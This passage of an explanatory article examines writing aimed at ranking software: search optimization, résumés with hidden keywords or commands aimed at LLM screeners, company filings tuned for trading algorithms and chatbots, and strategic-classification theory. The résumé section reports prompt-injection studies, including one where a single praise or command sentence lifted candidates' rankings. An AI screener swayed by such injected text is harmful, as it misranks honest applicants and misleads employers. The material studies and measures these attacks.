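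Search has also affected what magazines and newspapers publish. They were the most common newcomers among the top sites in the product study. The researchers took this as a hint that adding a low-quality review section is a profitable way to support a magazine's main work. HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, accused Better Homes & Gardens, Popular Science, BuzzFeed and others of ranking well with poor reviews while independent testers lost traffic. Google took the accusations seriously, according to Search Engine Journal. HouseFresh competes with these magazines, so it isn't neutral, but the study's table also shows many magazines and very few authentic testers.

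Google tries to allow for legitimate commercial sections in its policies. In one of its examples, a news site starts a cooking section with affiliate links to grocery stores, and a freelancer interviews celebrity chefs for it. Google would be unlikely to take action, because the articles are original and the site takes responsibility for them. It would probably act against a business publication that hosted an unsigned, copied article with links to sellers of CBD oil.

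Some changes people make for search engines also help readers. If a clinic retitles a page from "Welcome!" to "Opening hours and parking", the new title helps both Google and patients identify what the page is about. Google also recommends clear headings, fast loading and code that marks the parts of a page. This code makes the page easier for blind people to use with screen readers. In the product study, higher-ranked pages scored as easier to read on a standard readability formula and had more headings relative to their length.

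Readers may still trust a heavily optimized page less. Bevendorff and colleagues cite a user study of medical websites by Sebastian Schultheiß and colleagues, in which people saw less expertise in more optimized pages. This could mean that SEO makes medical writing worse, or that people with less medical expertise put more effort into SEO. Either way, a clearer title wouldn't hurt a clinic's page.

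## Résumés written for screening software

Job applicants, like site owners, compete for places in a ranking, but they almost never see it. An applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether software rejected the application, a recruiter preferred someone else, or nobody opened the file. Many blame the software, and some have responded by hiding text in their résumés.

### What applicant tracking software does

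An applicant tracking system (ATS) follows each applicant through the stages of hiring. Employers often pair an ATS with a second program that can score candidates and schedule interviews, according to *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. Together, the programs sort each résumé's contents into fields, compare the fields with the job's requirements, and rank or filter the applicants.

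Rumage (2025), in *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms*, explains that older screening systems looked for keywords from the job description. A newer one called Ashby can count negotiating deals as evidence of communication skills, even if the résumé doesn't use that phrase. Other systems still use keywords. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Millions of Résumés Never Make It Past the Bots*, the software company Workday says its product matches keywords in a résumé with the qualifications an employer has entered, then rates the applicant as a strong, good, fair or low match.

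Employers can also add knockout questions to the application form, such as whether the applicant can legally work in the United States or is available on weekends. A wrong answer can lead to automatic rejection, and no change to the résumé will prevent it.

### Does software reject most résumés?

Many career blogs claim that applicant tracking systems reject 75% of résumés before a person looks at them, usually without giving a source, as Enhancv's *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?* notes. In a survey by the job-search company Huntr, 66% of job seekers thought AI had rejected them at least once, and 42% said they would use AI to exaggerate on a résumé if it helped them get an interview, according to Past the Bots' *2 in 3 Job Seekers Claim They've Been Rejected by AI* (2026). The 66% figure measures suspicion, since rejected applicants rarely learn who or what made the decision.

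The best-known evidence on employers dates back to early 2020, when Fuller and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. More than 90% said their companies used recruiting software to rank or filter applicants at the start. For jobs that need some training but not a degree, 48% filtered out people with an employment gap of more than six months. Such a filter excludes even well-qualified applicants who took that time off to care for a sick spouse.

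For highly skilled jobs, 88% of the executives agreed that their hiring process screened out people who could do the work but didn't match the exact criteria, though this includes those who said it happened only "sometimes". Most also estimated that filtering eliminated at least half of all candidates. That is not far from the popular belief, but the executives may not have handled the applications themselves. Some of the people eliminated presumably lacked a license or degree that the job really required.

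Enhancv, which sells résumé-building software, interviewed 25 American recruiters in September and October 2025. All but two said their systems did not automatically reject anyone because of a résumé's content or design. The other two had set a minimum, such as a match score of 75%. Eleven recruiters had software that produced a match score, and most of them treated it as a rough guide.

The sample is so small that, even if the recruiters had been chosen at random, the true share who reject applicants by content could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. Enhancv's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It identifies the two recruiters as users of Bullhorn and BambooHR, but elsewhere describes a user of a third product, Phenom, who automatically rejects low scores. Still, the interviews suggest that automatic rejection by content is much less common than applicants think.

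The recruiters blamed the number of applications. One expected 400 or 500 for a data analyst job within a week, and another often received 2,000 for a software engineering job. Some stopped reading once they had enough good candidates. A résumé that the software ranks 900th out of 1,000 may therefore go unread even though the system never rejects it. The University of Kentucky careers page *Yes, Virginia, ATS do reject candidates based on the keywords* (2024) treats keyword ranking as a form of rejection. Recruiters and applicants disagree partly about what counts as rejection.

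A lawsuit may produce better evidence. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, accuses Workday of supplying screening software that discriminates by age, among other things, and Workday denies it. Workday said in court filings that 1.1 billion applications were rejected with its tools during the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). It's unclear how many of those rejections were automatic, because a recruiter who reads a résumé and then clicks a button in Workday is also using its tools. Workday must also face claims in California over its screening software, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

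Employers also give applicants a reason to add keywords by asking for more than they need. In the 2020 survey, 72% of employers reused old advertisements with little or no change for jobs below degree level, so requirements tended to accumulate over the years. Yet 47% said half or fewer of the people they hired for these jobs met every listed requirement. An applicant who honestly leaves out a skill they lack may lose points for something the employer would have overlooked.

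### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

Most keyword stuffing in résumés is visible and hard to distinguish from an ordinary list of skills. Hidden text is easier to count, because software can compare what a file contains with what a person would see on the page. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this comparison to 196,682 résumés from the recruiting platform hireEZ. Its detector first picked out text that a reader probably couldn't see. OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified that text as either hidden to influence the screening or accidental, such as a fragment of a watermark.

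The résumés came from two sources: a product that matches applicants to jobs, and the tracking systems of several employers.

| | Matching product | Tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Flagged résumés with hidden keywords or qualifications | 90.5% | 95.7% |
| Flagged résumés with hidden commands | 9.5% | 4.3% |

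Zhang and colleagues call all 2,030 flagged résumés prompt injections, but more than 90% contained only material that would look normal in a résumé, most often lists of skills. By their percentages, only about 140 résumés contained a command, or roughly one in 1,400 of all those studied. However, Duke University's press release on the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), describes the flagged 1% as résumés with hidden instructions.

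The researchers suggest that hidden keywords are more common than hidden commands because they are more likely to work. Screening software that sorts a résumé into fields can put a hidden skill in the skills field, but it may discard a command before any language model receives it. Habit may be another reason. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening with language models was common, much as website owners had once filled an invisible tag with search terms.

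Hidden keywords are also harder to recognize from the text alone. The researchers tried three general detectors for prompt injection on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 had hidden text. Two found no more than seven of the 100. The third found 87, but only by flagging nearly every résumé. The new detector did better because it also used the appearance of the page. It cost about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, so an employer can afford to check every application.

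Zhang and colleagues checked samples of the detector's decisions by hand and estimated that 86% of its flags were correct. They describe the 1% rate as a conservative lower bound because the detector must have missed some cases. But in the data they checked, false flags outnumbered known misses. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that neither this detector nor a second one had flagged, but a sample that small can't rule out hidden text in 2% or 3% of such résumés, which would be more than the rate they were trying to measure. About 1% is a reasonable estimate, but the true figure could be somewhat lower or much higher.

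The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, a reprinted New York Times article, gives figures from two other companies. The hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of résumés in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, while the staffing firm ManpowerGroup detected hidden text in about 10% of those it scanned with AI. ManpowerGroup may have counted accidental hidden text that hireEZ's detector would have excluded, or it may attract different applicants.

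Hidden text is not always dishonest. The researchers did not check whether applicants had the skills listed in their hidden text, and one of them, Tianlong Chen, told Duke that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text. Rates of hidden text did not differ greatly between groups of applicants. People with master's degrees had a slightly higher rate than those with bachelor's degrees. The rate among people with doctorates was about half the average, but this is based on only 12 flagged résumés.

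### A falling rate and a rising number

In the longer dataset, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the shorter dataset, the share fell from about 1.5% in the middle of 2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

Duke's press release describes a trend in the opposite direction. Kingery writes that the rate seems to have increased considerably since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and cites a sevenfold rise in numbers between July 2024 and November 2025. Those dates match the shorter dataset, for which the researchers estimated the monthly number of flagged résumés by multiplying two figures:

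$$\text{number of flagged résumés} = \text{rate} \times \text{all résumés received}$$

The number of flagged résumés can rise while the percentage flagged falls if enough additional résumés arrive. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 résumés in one month and flags 1.5% of them, or 150. If it later receives 105,000 and flags 1.0%, it flags 1,050, seven times as many. A roughly tenfold rise in hireEZ's total résumé volume would reconcile the press release with the study.

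The product had probably gained customers, since people in general are unlikely to have sent ten times as many applications in 16 months. The sevenfold rise means hireEZ has more hidden text to deal with, but it doesn't show that applicants became more likely to hide text. The comparison with ChatGPT's release doesn't work either, because the rate in the longer dataset did not rise in 2023. Zhang and colleagues add to the confusion by writing in their abstract that prevalence has increased noticeably over the past one to two years.

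The researchers attribute the rise in 2024 to growing public awareness of prompt injection. However, most of the hidden text was keywords rather than commands, so a social media trend may explain the rise better. Rumage reports that a tip about hiding job-related text spread on TikTok that year. The researchers suspect that the later fall happened because applicants became more cautious as employers learned of the practice. Some applicants may instead have found hiding methods that the detector misses, just as users of essay templates switched to new ones after Pearson released its detector.

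The study also does not show whether hidden text works. The résumés came without records of who got an interview, and the researchers chose not to test hidden text on live systems because doing so might have harmed real applicants. Neil Gong, one of the researchers, said in the press release that such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, but the study offers no evidence for this.

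### A contest for ten places

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how adding text to a résumé affects its ranking. They gave a language model an advertisement for an IT support job and ten résumés for made-up applicants, and told it to rank them from 1 to 10. The résumés used the same template, and in the first experiment all ten candidates had five years of experience. The researchers then added one sentence to a single résumé and compared its rank before and after. The sentence either praised the candidate or commanded the model to favor them, but added no qualifications. They repeated this 100 times with the résumés in random order.

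In a second experiment, half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five. The table shows how many places the résumé with the extra sentence gained on average.

| Who added the sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.16 | 4.09 | 0.64 | 2.36 |
| A more experienced candidate | 1.46 | 1.96 | 0.11 | 1.03 |
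| A less experienced candidate | 3.04 | 6.50 | −0.04 | 2.64 |

The average place among ten is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places, and a gain of 4.16 is close to that. On DeepSeek-V3.2, one sentence of self-praise was usually enough to put a candidate at or near the top of a group of equals. Praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, which was more susceptible to a command.

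Baxi and colleagues then added the sentence to more of the equal résumés. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the advantage shrank with each addition and was close to zero once about 80% of the résumés contained the sentence. GPT-4o-mini's response to commands followed a similar pattern.

Most of this decline is a matter of arithmetic. As in search results, a candidate can move up only if another moves down. Suppose that k of the ten equal candidates add the sentence, and that the model always ranks them above everyone else. They fill places 1 to k, so their average place is (k + 1)/2, and their average gain is:

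$$5.5 - \frac{k+1}{2} = \frac{10-k}{2}$$

The candidates who didn't add the sentence fall by an average of k/2 places.

| Candidates who add the sentence | Average gain for each of them | Average loss for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

The gains in the experiment approached zero sooner than this, so the sentence probably also had less effect on the model when most résumés contained it.

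Each of the ten candidates has a reason to add the sentence, although if they all do, the ranking is no better for any of them on average. A candidate gains a lot by being the only one to add it. When nearly everyone adds it, doing so gains almost nothing compared with the original ranking, but leaving it out could drop a candidate several places. Real applicants seem to be far from the point where nearly everyone does this. If 1% of them hide text, a job with 500 applicants will attract about five such résumés, and most of those will hide keywords, which the experiment didn't test.

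Differences in experience limited the effect of praise but did not eliminate it. If DeepSeek-V3.2 normally ranked the five more experienced candidates first, the others' average place was 8. A less experienced candidate who overtook only the others with five years of experience would gain two places on average. Praise actually raised them by 3.04 places, so some must have overtaken people with twice their experience. They moved up in only 41% of trials, so when praise worked, it raised them by at least seven places on average. A command worked in 93% of trials. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which seems too mild for that result.

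All ten candidates met the advertised minimum of five years' experience, so none of these reversals ranked an unqualified person first. Years of experience are also only a proxy for ability, and real résumés differ in many other ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. The researchers tested only one job advertisement, two models and one set of instructions. They recommend that employers have software extract specific evidence from résumés rather than weigh applicants' self-assessments, and that people check the borderline cases.

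### When recruiters find the text

Mike Peditto, a recruiter whom Rumage interviewed, thinks very few companies simply give a résumé to ChatGPT and ask whether the candidate is good. If he is right, Baxi and colleagues' results would apply to few real jobs. Peditto also points out that a recruiter who gets an AI recommendation still reads the résumé and can ignore the advice.

Hidden text can also lose an applicant the job. An ATS discards formatting when it extracts text, so a recruiter who opens the extracted version can see the hidden words. Peditto said the recruiters he had spoken to almost always eliminated candidates who hid text. Natalie Park, a recruiter for the software company Commercetools, told The New York Times that she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the applicant. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, said some managers see the trick as a sign of original thinking,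 but the applicant he caught did not get the job.

Some applicants, however, say the trick helped them. One recent graduate told the newspaper she got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal résumé, and six from about 30 after adding hidden commands. If the commands had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large in her favor only about one time in 200. But thousands of people have tried the trick, so a few should see such an improvement by luck. Reporters are more likely to hear from them than from people who still got no reply. She may also have applied for different jobs the second time.

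Recruiters' evidence has the opposite bias, because they know only about the hidden text they find. ManpowerGroup said some commands get past its software and it discovers them afterward. A recruiter who never noticed a successful trick would remember the applicant as a good candidate. Neither side can therefore show how often hidden text helps, but recruiters can show that getting caught hurts applicants.

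Honest applicants can lose out even when the trick fails. Rumage reports that recruiters are tightening their software's filters because they receive so many AI-generated applications, and a stricter filter also removes people who wrote their own. If recruiters stop trusting match scores, a well-matched applicant gains less from a high score. A recruiter argues in MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026) that hiring now favors people who can communicate with machines over people who can do the work. For example, an excellent nurse who has never heard of keyword matching could lose a place to a weaker nurse who knows about it.

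Efforts to catch cheats can also harm honest applicants. If hireEZ's detector flags 1,000 résumés and 86% of the flags are correct, the other 140 applicants hid nothing on purpose. Some of the 860 correctly flagged applicants may have downloaded a template that already contained hidden text. At hireEZ, people make the final screening decisions, so they can check what the detector found. An employer that automatically rejected every flagged résumé would reject these applicants for cheating, and they might never find out why.

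## Company reports written for trading algorithms

Job applicants rarely find out who or what read their résumés, but public companies in the United States can learn more about their readers. They file annual reports (10-Ks) and quarterly reports (10-Qs) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts them on its EDGAR website. From 2003 to mid-2017, the SEC kept a public log of downloads. Finance researchers have used the log to test whether companies write differently when more of their readers are machines.

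### Who downloads the filings

*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) counted how often software downloaded companies' annual and quarterly reports (10-Ks and 10-Qs) in the week after they were published. It classified an internet address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in one day, and also included any web crawlers identified in the download log. Automated downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and from 39% to 78% of all downloads.

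Investors who want to trade on a report have to act before the price moves, and no analyst can read thousands of reports in an afternoon. Software can extract the figures within seconds and estimate whether the language is positive or negative, which researchers call its sentiment. Five of the ten investors with the most automated downloads of reports were hedge funds that trade on mathematical models, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, and the other five were banks.

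But the top 20 investors made only about 2.5 million automated downloads between 2004 and 2016, less than 2% of the total for 2016 alone. Data companies, academics and funds using other addresses may account for many of the rest. A download also doesn't prove that anyone traded on the report.

Cao and colleagues estimated how many machines would read a new report by averaging the automated downloads of the company's reports over the previous four quarters and taking the logarithm. Their other two measures were the share of the company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs, and the proportion of people with IT degrees in the states where the company's investors had their headquarters. The last measure is indirect, but most investors chose their headquarters before they used AI, and the companies had no say in the choice.

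### Reports that software can parse

The researchers scored each report's machine readability on five features: how easily software could separate tables from text, extract numbers, and identify what a table contained; whether the report included all the necessary information; and how many of its characters were standard. A person might not notice the difference between a low-scoring report and a high-scoring one. A 2005 report from the restaurant company Applebee's scored −1.09 and a 2012 report from Bank of Hawaii scored 1.37, but the sample pages look similar in a web browser.

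Reports were more readable when a company had more machine readers. The estimated coefficient was 0.078, and the standard deviations of readership and readability were 1.763 and 0.584:

$$\frac{0.078 \times 1.763}{0.584} \approx 0.24$$

An increase of one standard deviation in machine readership was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in readability. Other downloads had no such relationship with readability, though they should have if well-run companies simply produced more readable reports and attracted more readers of every kind.

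The law also changed during this period. In 2009, the SEC adopted rules requiring companies to supply their financial statements in XBRL, a machine-readable format (SEC, 2026). Readability had risen fastest before then, and the researchers adjusted for the year, so the rules can't explain the whole association. But the rules took effect in stages until 2011, so they could explain part of it if companies with many machine readers had to comply first.

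Clearer tables, like Dana's single-column résumé, help software read a document without changing its claims, but they don't help all investors equally. When machine readership was one standard deviation higher, the first profitable trade after a filing came 13 to 22 seconds sooner. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened by about 0.14 percentage points, probably because dealers feared trading with someone whose software had already read the report. A slower investor would then pay slightly more to trade.

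### The word list of 2011

Researchers used to measure the sentiment of company reports with a general list of negative words from a Harvard psychological dictionary. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) showed that this list suited 10-Ks badly. Almost three-quarters of the words it counted as negative were not usually negative in finance, including "tax", "cost", "liability" and the "vice" in "vice president".

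The 2011 paper "When Is a Liability Not a Liability?" listed 2,337 words that usually have a negative meaning in financial reports, including "misstatement", "litigation" and "felony". Companies that used more of these words tended to have lower stock returns in the days after filing, while Harvard's general list of negative words showed no clear pattern. The new list became a leading tool for trading software and academic research.

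The list also showed companies which words to avoid. "The restructuring led to the termination of 200 contracts" contains two of them, "restructuring" and "termination". "We simplified the division and ended 200 contracts" means much the same to a human reader, but a program that counts those two words would rate it as less negative.

Cao and colleagues compared reports from 2004 to 2010 with reports from 2012 to 2016. In simplified form, they estimated:

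$$\text{negative words} = \beta_1(\text{machine readership} \times \text{after 2011}) + \beta_2(\text{machine readership}) + \text{controls}$$

The coefficient β₁ measures how much the relationship between machine readership and negative words changed after 2011. The table converts it into words, using the estimate that compares each company with itself over time.

| | Finance list | Harvard list |
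|---|---|---|
| Average negative words per 10,000 | 163 | 404 |
| Change after 2011 for one standard deviation more machine readership | −9 | +5 |

The drop was small, at nine words in 10,000 or about 5% of the average, but it occurred only for the list that trading software had started to use. Companies trying to sound more cheerful to everyone would be expected to cut words from both lists. Human readers already knew what "termination" meant, while a program that adopted the new list would have started counting it. The increase in Harvard words suggests that some companies switched to synonyms that weren't on the new list, but the increase was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the analysis.

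The timing also supports this explanation. The gap between finance-list and Harvard counts moved in parallel for the third of reports with the most expected machine readers and the third with the fewest until 2011, then diverged. Finance papers take about three years to get published, and the time varies a lot, so the list's publication is unlikely to have coincided by chance with a change in language that companies were about to make anyway.

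### Did the news change instead?

Loughran and McDonald posted a draft of the paper online in January 2009, so a fund could have used it two years before publication. But other researchers had cited the paper only 10 times before 2011, compared with 243 times by 2013, so most people probably learned of it after it was published.

A harder problem is that companies may have had less bad news to report as they recovered from the financial crisis. Among the words that only the finance list counted, those that declined most included "restructuring", "termination", "restatement" and "misstatement". A real fall in restatements would lower the finance count and leave the Harvard count unchanged, just as deliberate avoidance of the word would, so we can't distinguish these explanations by comparing the two lists.

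But better news could explain the main result only if bad events declined more at companies with many machine readers. Cao and colleagues adjusted for profits, sales growth and stock returns. When they also adjusted for accounting misstatements, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives, the estimated gap between the lists barely changed, from −0.079 to −0.078. This further check did not include restructurings, however. Large, heavily traded companies have more machine readers, and they may have finished restructuring sooner after the crisis.

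Changes in other kinds of words are harder to attribute to good news. Loughran and McDonald had also published four lists of words, covering lawsuits, uncertainty, strong confidence, and weak confidence. After 2011, companies with many machine readers used fewer words from all four. Better business might make a company write "possibly" less often, but it's hard to see why it would do the same for "always". Investors had reacted badly to both kinds of word in Loughran and McDonald's study, which gave companies a reason to avoid them.

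### Which companies adapt most

Cao and colleagues also built a mathematical model of a company that can make its wording more positive. With simpler symbols, its best amount of added positivity is:

$$a = \frac{k}{4c} \times \frac{V}{V+N}$$

Here k is how much the company gains from a higher share price, and c is the cost of exaggerating, such as the risk of a lawsuit. V is the uncertainty about the company's value, and N is the noise that poor machine readability adds. If c doubles, the company exaggerates half as much. Formatting tables more clearly is harmless in itself, but it reduces N, so software trades more on what it reads and the company can profit more from exaggerated wording.

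The data partly support the model. Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits reduced their use of the listed words less than other companies did (coefficients of −0.054 and −0.090, p = 0.027). Companies that were about to raise money, and so had more to gain from a high share price, reduced it more than others (−0.102 and −0.075). The evidence for this second difference is weaker (p = 0.071), and both p-values come from one-sided tests, which are easier to pass than two-sided ones.

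The model assumes that traders don't fully correct for the exaggeration, but they could learn over time to discount wording that companies can easily change. The finance list did become less useful for predicting stock returns after 2011. This fits Goodhart's law, but published trading signals often weaken anyway as more investors use them.

### BERT and executives' voices

In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that interprets words in context, so replacing "termination" with a synonym is less likely to fool it than to fool a program that counts words. Cao and colleagues used a version of BERT trained on financial text to classify sentences in the section of the 10-K where managers discuss the company's results. After 2018, companies with more AI-equipped investors reduced their share of negative sentences relative to other companies.

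This second event makes it less likely that the 2011 result was a coincidence, but the evidence from it is weaker. The data ended in 2019 and the researchers left out 2018, so they had only one year of reports written after BERT's release. They also had no equivalent of the Harvard list to separate writing for machines from writing for people, who might also prefer fewer negative sentences.

Executives may adapt their speech too. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment company Man Group, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up. Cao and colleagues ran voice-analysis software on 43,462 recordings of companies' earnings calls with investors between 2010 and 2016. When machine readership was one standard deviation higher, the software rated executives' voices 0.28 standard deviations more positive on average. The link with excitement was much weaker.

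The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for whether earnings had beaten forecasts. But they had no event that would allow a before-and-after comparison, and they estimated how many machines were processing the audio from downloads of written reports. The pattern could also arise if companies that attract hedge funds hire better speech coaches for their human audience.

### Reports for language models

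Investors now give company reports to chatbots, and the companies that help prepare those reports have started to offer advice on writing for chatbots. DFIN (2026), which sells services for company filings, tells clients not to alternate between "Adjusted EBITDA", a measure of profit, and "Adj. EBITDA". Machine-readable tags, such as those in the XBRL format, still help. Thomson Reuters' *XBRL cuts AI errors in reading company filings, study finds* describes research in which models rarely invented figures but could still pick the wrong one from a real filing.

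Other changes are less helpful to investors. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down bad news, though it doesn't name any. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students try this in class. They can't reword a report, but they can reorder its sections, which can work because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias.

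Length alone may be enough to hide a problem. In an exploratory test on 20 real filings, *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) measured how deleting a disclosure changed a model's investment judgment. In excerpts of about 2,000 tokens (perhaps 1,500 words), deleting clearly bad news raised the judgment by 0.042 on average, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. Deleting a disclosure from the complete filings had no measurable effect, even though the model could find the disclosure in all 20 when asked to look for it.

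A model may therefore correctly answer an investor's question about a specific lawsuit but fail to account for it when asked only whether to buy the stock. These results suggest that a report's length can still matter, at least when investors ask for an overall judgment, although Levy told Bloomberg that AI makes the SEC's campaign for shorter reports increasingly irrelevant.

*Bloated Disclosures* (2023) found that ChatGPT's summaries made positive reports sound more positive and negative ones more negative. The summaries also explained stock market reactions better than the full reports did, so they were useful despite the exaggeration. But if a company made its language slightly more positive, the summary an investor reads might change by more than the report did.

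To measure how far companies already write for AI, Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem had ChatGPT and Gemini rate 80 management discussions of results (MD&As) from 20 large American companies between 2021 and 2024 (*The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). *Writing MD&A for Robots* (Ervine, 2025) reports that by 2024, more than 60% of the companies scored high for both machine-friendly writing and signs of manipulation.

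Companies with weak finances had higher manipulation scores, but one of the signs of manipulation was upbeat language despite poor results, which a company with good results can't show. The study also had no comparison like the one between the two word lists. Clear headings and an impersonal tone could come from lawyers or from employees who drafted the text with AI.

*More Than Human* analyzed earnings calls from 2015 to 2024 and found that AI-generated language was more positive than other language. But managers with stronger incentives to mislead investors used it less, so AI-written language isn't necessarily a sign of deception.

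Companies can also respond by disclosing less. In *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, Bertomeu predicts that AI errors will give companies more reason to withhold information. If a model sometimes invents information, investors have less trust in its account of a real announcement, and they find it harder to tell when a company has said nothing. Evidence from the period around ChatGPT's release was consistent with this prediction.

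Companies have less freedom with numbers than with words. In *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Cao, Liang and Moon argue that machine readers could leave managers less room to shade their financial statements, because figures are easier to verify than tone. A company can easily replace "termination" with a milder word, but if it changes its reported profit, software can compare the new figure with the rest of the accounts.

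## Better text or only a better score

Some features of a text are much easier to fake than others. Economists and computer scientists have built models based on these differences to work out when a scoring rule leads people to do better work and when it only leads them to raise their scores. Online job markets have since provided a test, because AI tools suddenly made one kind of careful writing almost effortless.

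### Stricter rules and who pays for them

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant sees the rule and can change those features at a cost. Contestant makes a change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the acceptance is worth. Jury knows this and looks for the rule that will be most accurate after Contestant responds.

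Their example is a school that predicts children's success from the number of books in their homes. The number is a good predictor until parents hear about it and buy books nobody reads. Suppose that children from homes with at least 100 books deserve a place, and that any family would buy up to 50 more to get in. If the school requires 100 books, every family that started with at least 50 gets in. If it requires 150, only families that started with at least 100 get in, so the school admits exactly the children who deserve a place.

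The school could instead try to keep its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues don't think this is reliable, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, as some TikTok creators tried to do. When Hardt and colleagues tested their own classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, it was more accurate than a standard one, even when spammers gamed it only a little and the estimates of how hard gaming was for them were somewhat wrong.

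The stricter rule has a cost, however. A family with 100 books already deserved a place, and now has to buy 50 more for nothing. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this the social burden, and define it as the average cost of getting accepted for people who deserve it:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{lowest cost of being accepted} \mid \text{deserves acceptance}\right]$$

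They proved, under fairly broad assumptions about costs, that any rule more accurate than the one an institution would choose if nobody gamed the system also imposes a larger burden. The school might therefore require only 120 books. Some undeserving children would get in, but no deserving family would have to buy more than 20.

The burden can also fall unevenly. If a rich family will buy 100 books and a poor one only 10, the 150-book rule admits a rich family that started with 50 and rejects a poor one that started with 130. Milli and colleagues showed that stricter rules can widen such gaps between groups, and illustrated this with American credit score data.

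### Weights that encourage better work

Hardt and colleagues' model treats every response to a rule like buying books, which by itself teaches a child nothing. The model measures the accuracy of decisions against what people were like before they responded to the rule. But a student who wants a higher test score may also study and learn the material.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) models people who can respond to evaluation by improving their work or by raising only their score. Each person divides limited effort among several actions, and each action raises one or more features. The evaluator sees only the features and combines them into a score.

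Suppose a program scores articles on two features. An hour spent finding evidence improves the article and adds 0.5 points to feature A, while an hour spent adding keywords adds 1 point to feature B without improving the article. The writer will add keywords because that raises the score faster.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Score gained per hour on evidence | Score gained per hour on keywords | What the writer does |
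|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Improves the article |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Games the score |

If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the two actions raise the score equally when 0.5w = 1 − w, so the designer has to give A more than two-thirds of the weight. The writer is no more honest in the first row than in the second. Real writers would probably do some of each, because the first few keywords usually help more than the fiftieth.

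Good work can also raise a score the most even when it isn't the quickest way to raise any single feature. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a unit of effort spent studying adds 2 points to a student's test and 2 to the homework. Cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and copying homework adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating on it raises the grade by 3 points and studying raises it by 2. If the teacher weights the test and homework equally, studying raises the grade by 2 points and either kind of cheating raises it by 1.5.

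Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out when this is possible. An evaluator can't encourage an action if some mix of other actions would raise every feature at least as much with less effort. To match an hour of studying, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total, so studying takes less time. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student would need only 24 minutes of each, or 48 minutes in total, and no choice of weights could make studying the best option.

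A more complicated formula wouldn't help either. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if any rule can encourage an action, a simple weighted sum can too. Their proof covers only rules that never lower the score when a feature's value rises. ETS's detector for BABEL essays breaks that condition because it treats extremely rare vocabulary as a warning sign.

In the article's example, keywords add nothing to feature A, so they can't replace evidence. But suppose the writer starts using a chatbot to invent statistics, and the program scores them the same as real ones. If this adds 2 points to A per hour, fifteen minutes of inventing statistics raises the score as much as an hour of research. Changing the weights will no longer help, so the designer has to measure something else, such as whether the cited sources exist. Pearson made a similar change when it added its template detector, and some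 coaches then began telling students to answer the question.

All this assumes that the writer knows the rule. A writer who wrongly believes the weights are equal will spend the hour on keywords, even if the weights are 0.7 for evidence and 0.3 for keywords. An evaluator who wants better articles therefore has a reason to tell writers that evidence counts for most. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who may not fully understand the rule or how their actions affect their features.

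### Muddled information

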